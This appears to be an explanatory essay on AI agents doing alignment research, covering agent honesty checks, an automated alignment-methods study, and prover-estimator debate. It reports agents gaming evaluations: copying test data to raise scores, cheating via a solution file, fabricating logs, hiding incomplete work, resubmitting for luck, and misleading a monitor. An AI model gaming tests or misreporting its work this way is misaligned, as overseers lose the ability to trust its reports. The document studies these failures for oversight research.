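The agents usually told Greenblatt the truth when he asked whether they had done what he wanted. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had really converted the program to asynchronous code, it said that it hadn't. Another agent wrote a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but accidentally included the answer to an intermediate step in each one. It showed him a neat sample without comment when he asked to see some examples, but immediately named the fault when he asked whether there were any issues.

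A researcher should probably ask an agent "Which parts of the instructions did you not complete?" before spending an hour on its summary, since asking takes seconds. OpenAI has tested confession training, which builds a similar question into the process. But an answer that reports no problems is weak evidence that there are none. When Schwartz asked Claude to double-check its work, it reported no more errors, though his plot was still largely fake.

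Some models are also much less candid than Greenblatt's agents. The researchers who tested DeepSeek also gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a coding task and then asked whether its work was fully complete and correct. In 92% of cases, the model noted in its private reasoning that it wasn't, but it admitted this in only 33% of its answers. On a puzzle where it could cheat by reading a file that contained the solution, the figures were 62% and 15%. When the researchers told the model that a grader would inspect its log of guesses, it cheated about as often as before and made up log entries in 26 of the 45 runs in which it cheated. This is another reason to have the harness write the log.

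A smaller experiment shows that the wording of a question can matter. A developer's spam filter learned from a few example messages in its prompt. He asked four models to add about ten more, and gave them the test messages he used to measure the filter's accuracy. Copying test messages into the prompt would raise the score without improving the filter. He ran each model 20 times and then told it, whether or not this was true, that some of its examples looked identical to test messages.

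| Model | Runs that copied test messages | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that kept copying after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |

Agents disclosed the copying in only 2 of the 26 runs where it happened. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't copied any messages, never disputed the complaint. Sonnet's agreement was partly justified, because it had written some examples that closely followed the pattern of the test messages. Still, a leading question can produce an admission from an agent that has done nothing wrong, and the researcher may then waste time looking for the fault. A neutral question is better, and in this case a program that compares the two sets of messages is better still, because it doesn't depend on the agent's answer.

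### Will newer models stop doing this?

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He was less hopeful about tasks on which experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice, but he doubted that this would fix the failures that are hardest to measure.

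Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, that it was the company's best-aligned model yet on nearly every measure. Greenblatt, relying only on public documents, guessed that it was somewhat better on the problems he described, but pointed out that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when told not to, much like earlier models. Anthropic then said that Claude Opus 4.7 had improved on many of these behaviours. But lenient self-checking was still common in Lee and colleagues' later benchmark, which included newer models.

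One employee of an AI company objected that Greenblatt's account left out the good news that current models don't seem to scheme against their developers or strategically cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. Other commenters thought many of the failures came from a lack of ability, in which case pointed questions would help less.

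### Alignment problems with a measurable target

Some alignment research has a target that a program can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. They chose ten kinds of failure that existing benchmarks test for, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared their results.

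Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. A method that achieved 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. A method also failed if the trained model did clearly worse on any of three tests of general ability.

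For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved on the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also tested selected methods on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison in the simulated conversations. These tests showed that the methods worked on the chosen measures, and they didn't require anyone to judge the agents' arguments for the methods.

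The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose an idea for one of seven failures. The agents overtook the best human idea for every failure, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

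They also changed how the agents reported their work. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, the data and the reasons for trying it. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an important detail. The harness then locked the paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons to fit them. The monitor's check would prevent some of the mismatches between paper and code that were so common in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, as long as the monitor detects them.

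Another check covered the full record of each of the 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the monitor (some did more than one of these). Only one cheat, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three methods for its failure. Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final review of suspected cheating, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the same model could recognise.

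People still had to judge whether these ten failures were the important ones and whether the benchmarks measured them well. Optimising for a single benchmark didn't improve results on other tests, so the choice of benchmarks matters a lot. Agents also can't optimise against a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a method could have damaged abilities they didn't measure.

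An early trial on a much stronger model has the same limits. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that model's score in the simulated conversations to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. The trial measured only the ten chosen failures, so it doesn't show that Sonnet nearly matched Anthropic's alignment work as a whole.

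### Splitting a claim into parts

Some researchers propose using debate to check claims that no benchmark can settle. Two AI models argue about a claim in front of a human judge. One splits the claim into simpler ones, the other challenges one of these, and they continue until they reach a point the judge can decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a dispute about a large pull request narrows to which version of a library a company uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

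A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding an error where nobody can find it, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. For example, the debaters might be given a number of several hundred digits that is the product of two large primes. Both can quickly test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. One of these ten claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which one to challenge.

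Prover–estimator debate gives the second model an easier job. Like the prover–verifier games used to train readable mathematics, it has one model make a case and another assess it, but here the second model doesn't have to reach a verdict on the whole argument:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
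4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

In each round, the prover earns a reward if it has correctly predicted an inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 90%, and the claim holds if at least two of three findings hold. If the estimator then gives each finding an independent 50% chance, the implied probability of the claim is only 50%. A prover that had called the 90% too high gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 times the round's stake, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the implied probability. The stakes rise from round to round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses when a later round exposes the estimator's false probabilities.

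In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, and suppose a judge could somehow settle the matter. The prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so its average gain would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator can therefore defend itself by giving reasonable probabilities, without finding the error.

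Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a form of soundness and completeness for this method. Let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims, and let d be the number of levels of subclaims. Then:

- completeness: an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does;
- soundness: for any prover, some estimator can hold its average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a small error.

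A prover that is always wrong can therefore earn no more than η against a good enough estimator, so honesty is the better strategy if η is small. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but much less than it would take to search the whole argument for the error.

### What a research argument would need

The guarantee for honest provers requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be right has ρ = 10, because if each part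 has a 10% chance of being wrong and no two fail together, one of them is always wrong.

With three levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ = 10. The error η has to be smaller than this reward, and the proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which is more than 65,000 in the first case and more than 100 million in the second. The bound also includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

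Many research arguments are delicate in this way. An experiment supports a hypothesis only if the data are sound, the code works, the comparison is fair, and the measurement captures what the hypothesis is about. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a shorter explanation of the method. In its comments, Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, noted that the method excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be right. If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the method rejects it along with the dishonest ones, which protects against false acceptance but may also exclude good research.

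Independent evidence can make an argument more stable. Suppose a conclusion follows if at least three of five findings are right, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the conclusion fails less than 1% of the time. If all five rely on the same faulty dataset, it can fail 10% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* stresses that the method can't verify this independence, though the post's author doesn't work on debate and hadn't had it checked. Brown-Cohen and Irving also say that someone needs a reason to believe the evidence is independent. Agents' findings often share code, data or an AI judge, so a person would have to look for common sources of error.

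The prover must also know the right answer to every subclaim, and the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. Irving suggests using the same or similar models for both roles, but that doesn't help when both share a mistaken belief about what makes an experiment fair. The human judge can be biased too. Irving is particularly worried about this in automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

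An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error. A proof assistant could check the corrected theorem, but not whether a given research argument meets the theorem's assumptions.

Models also may not learn to play their roles well. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training may not find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour, and did not become reliably truthful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. But their model had only about a billion parameters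 and sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about the behaviour of much larger models.
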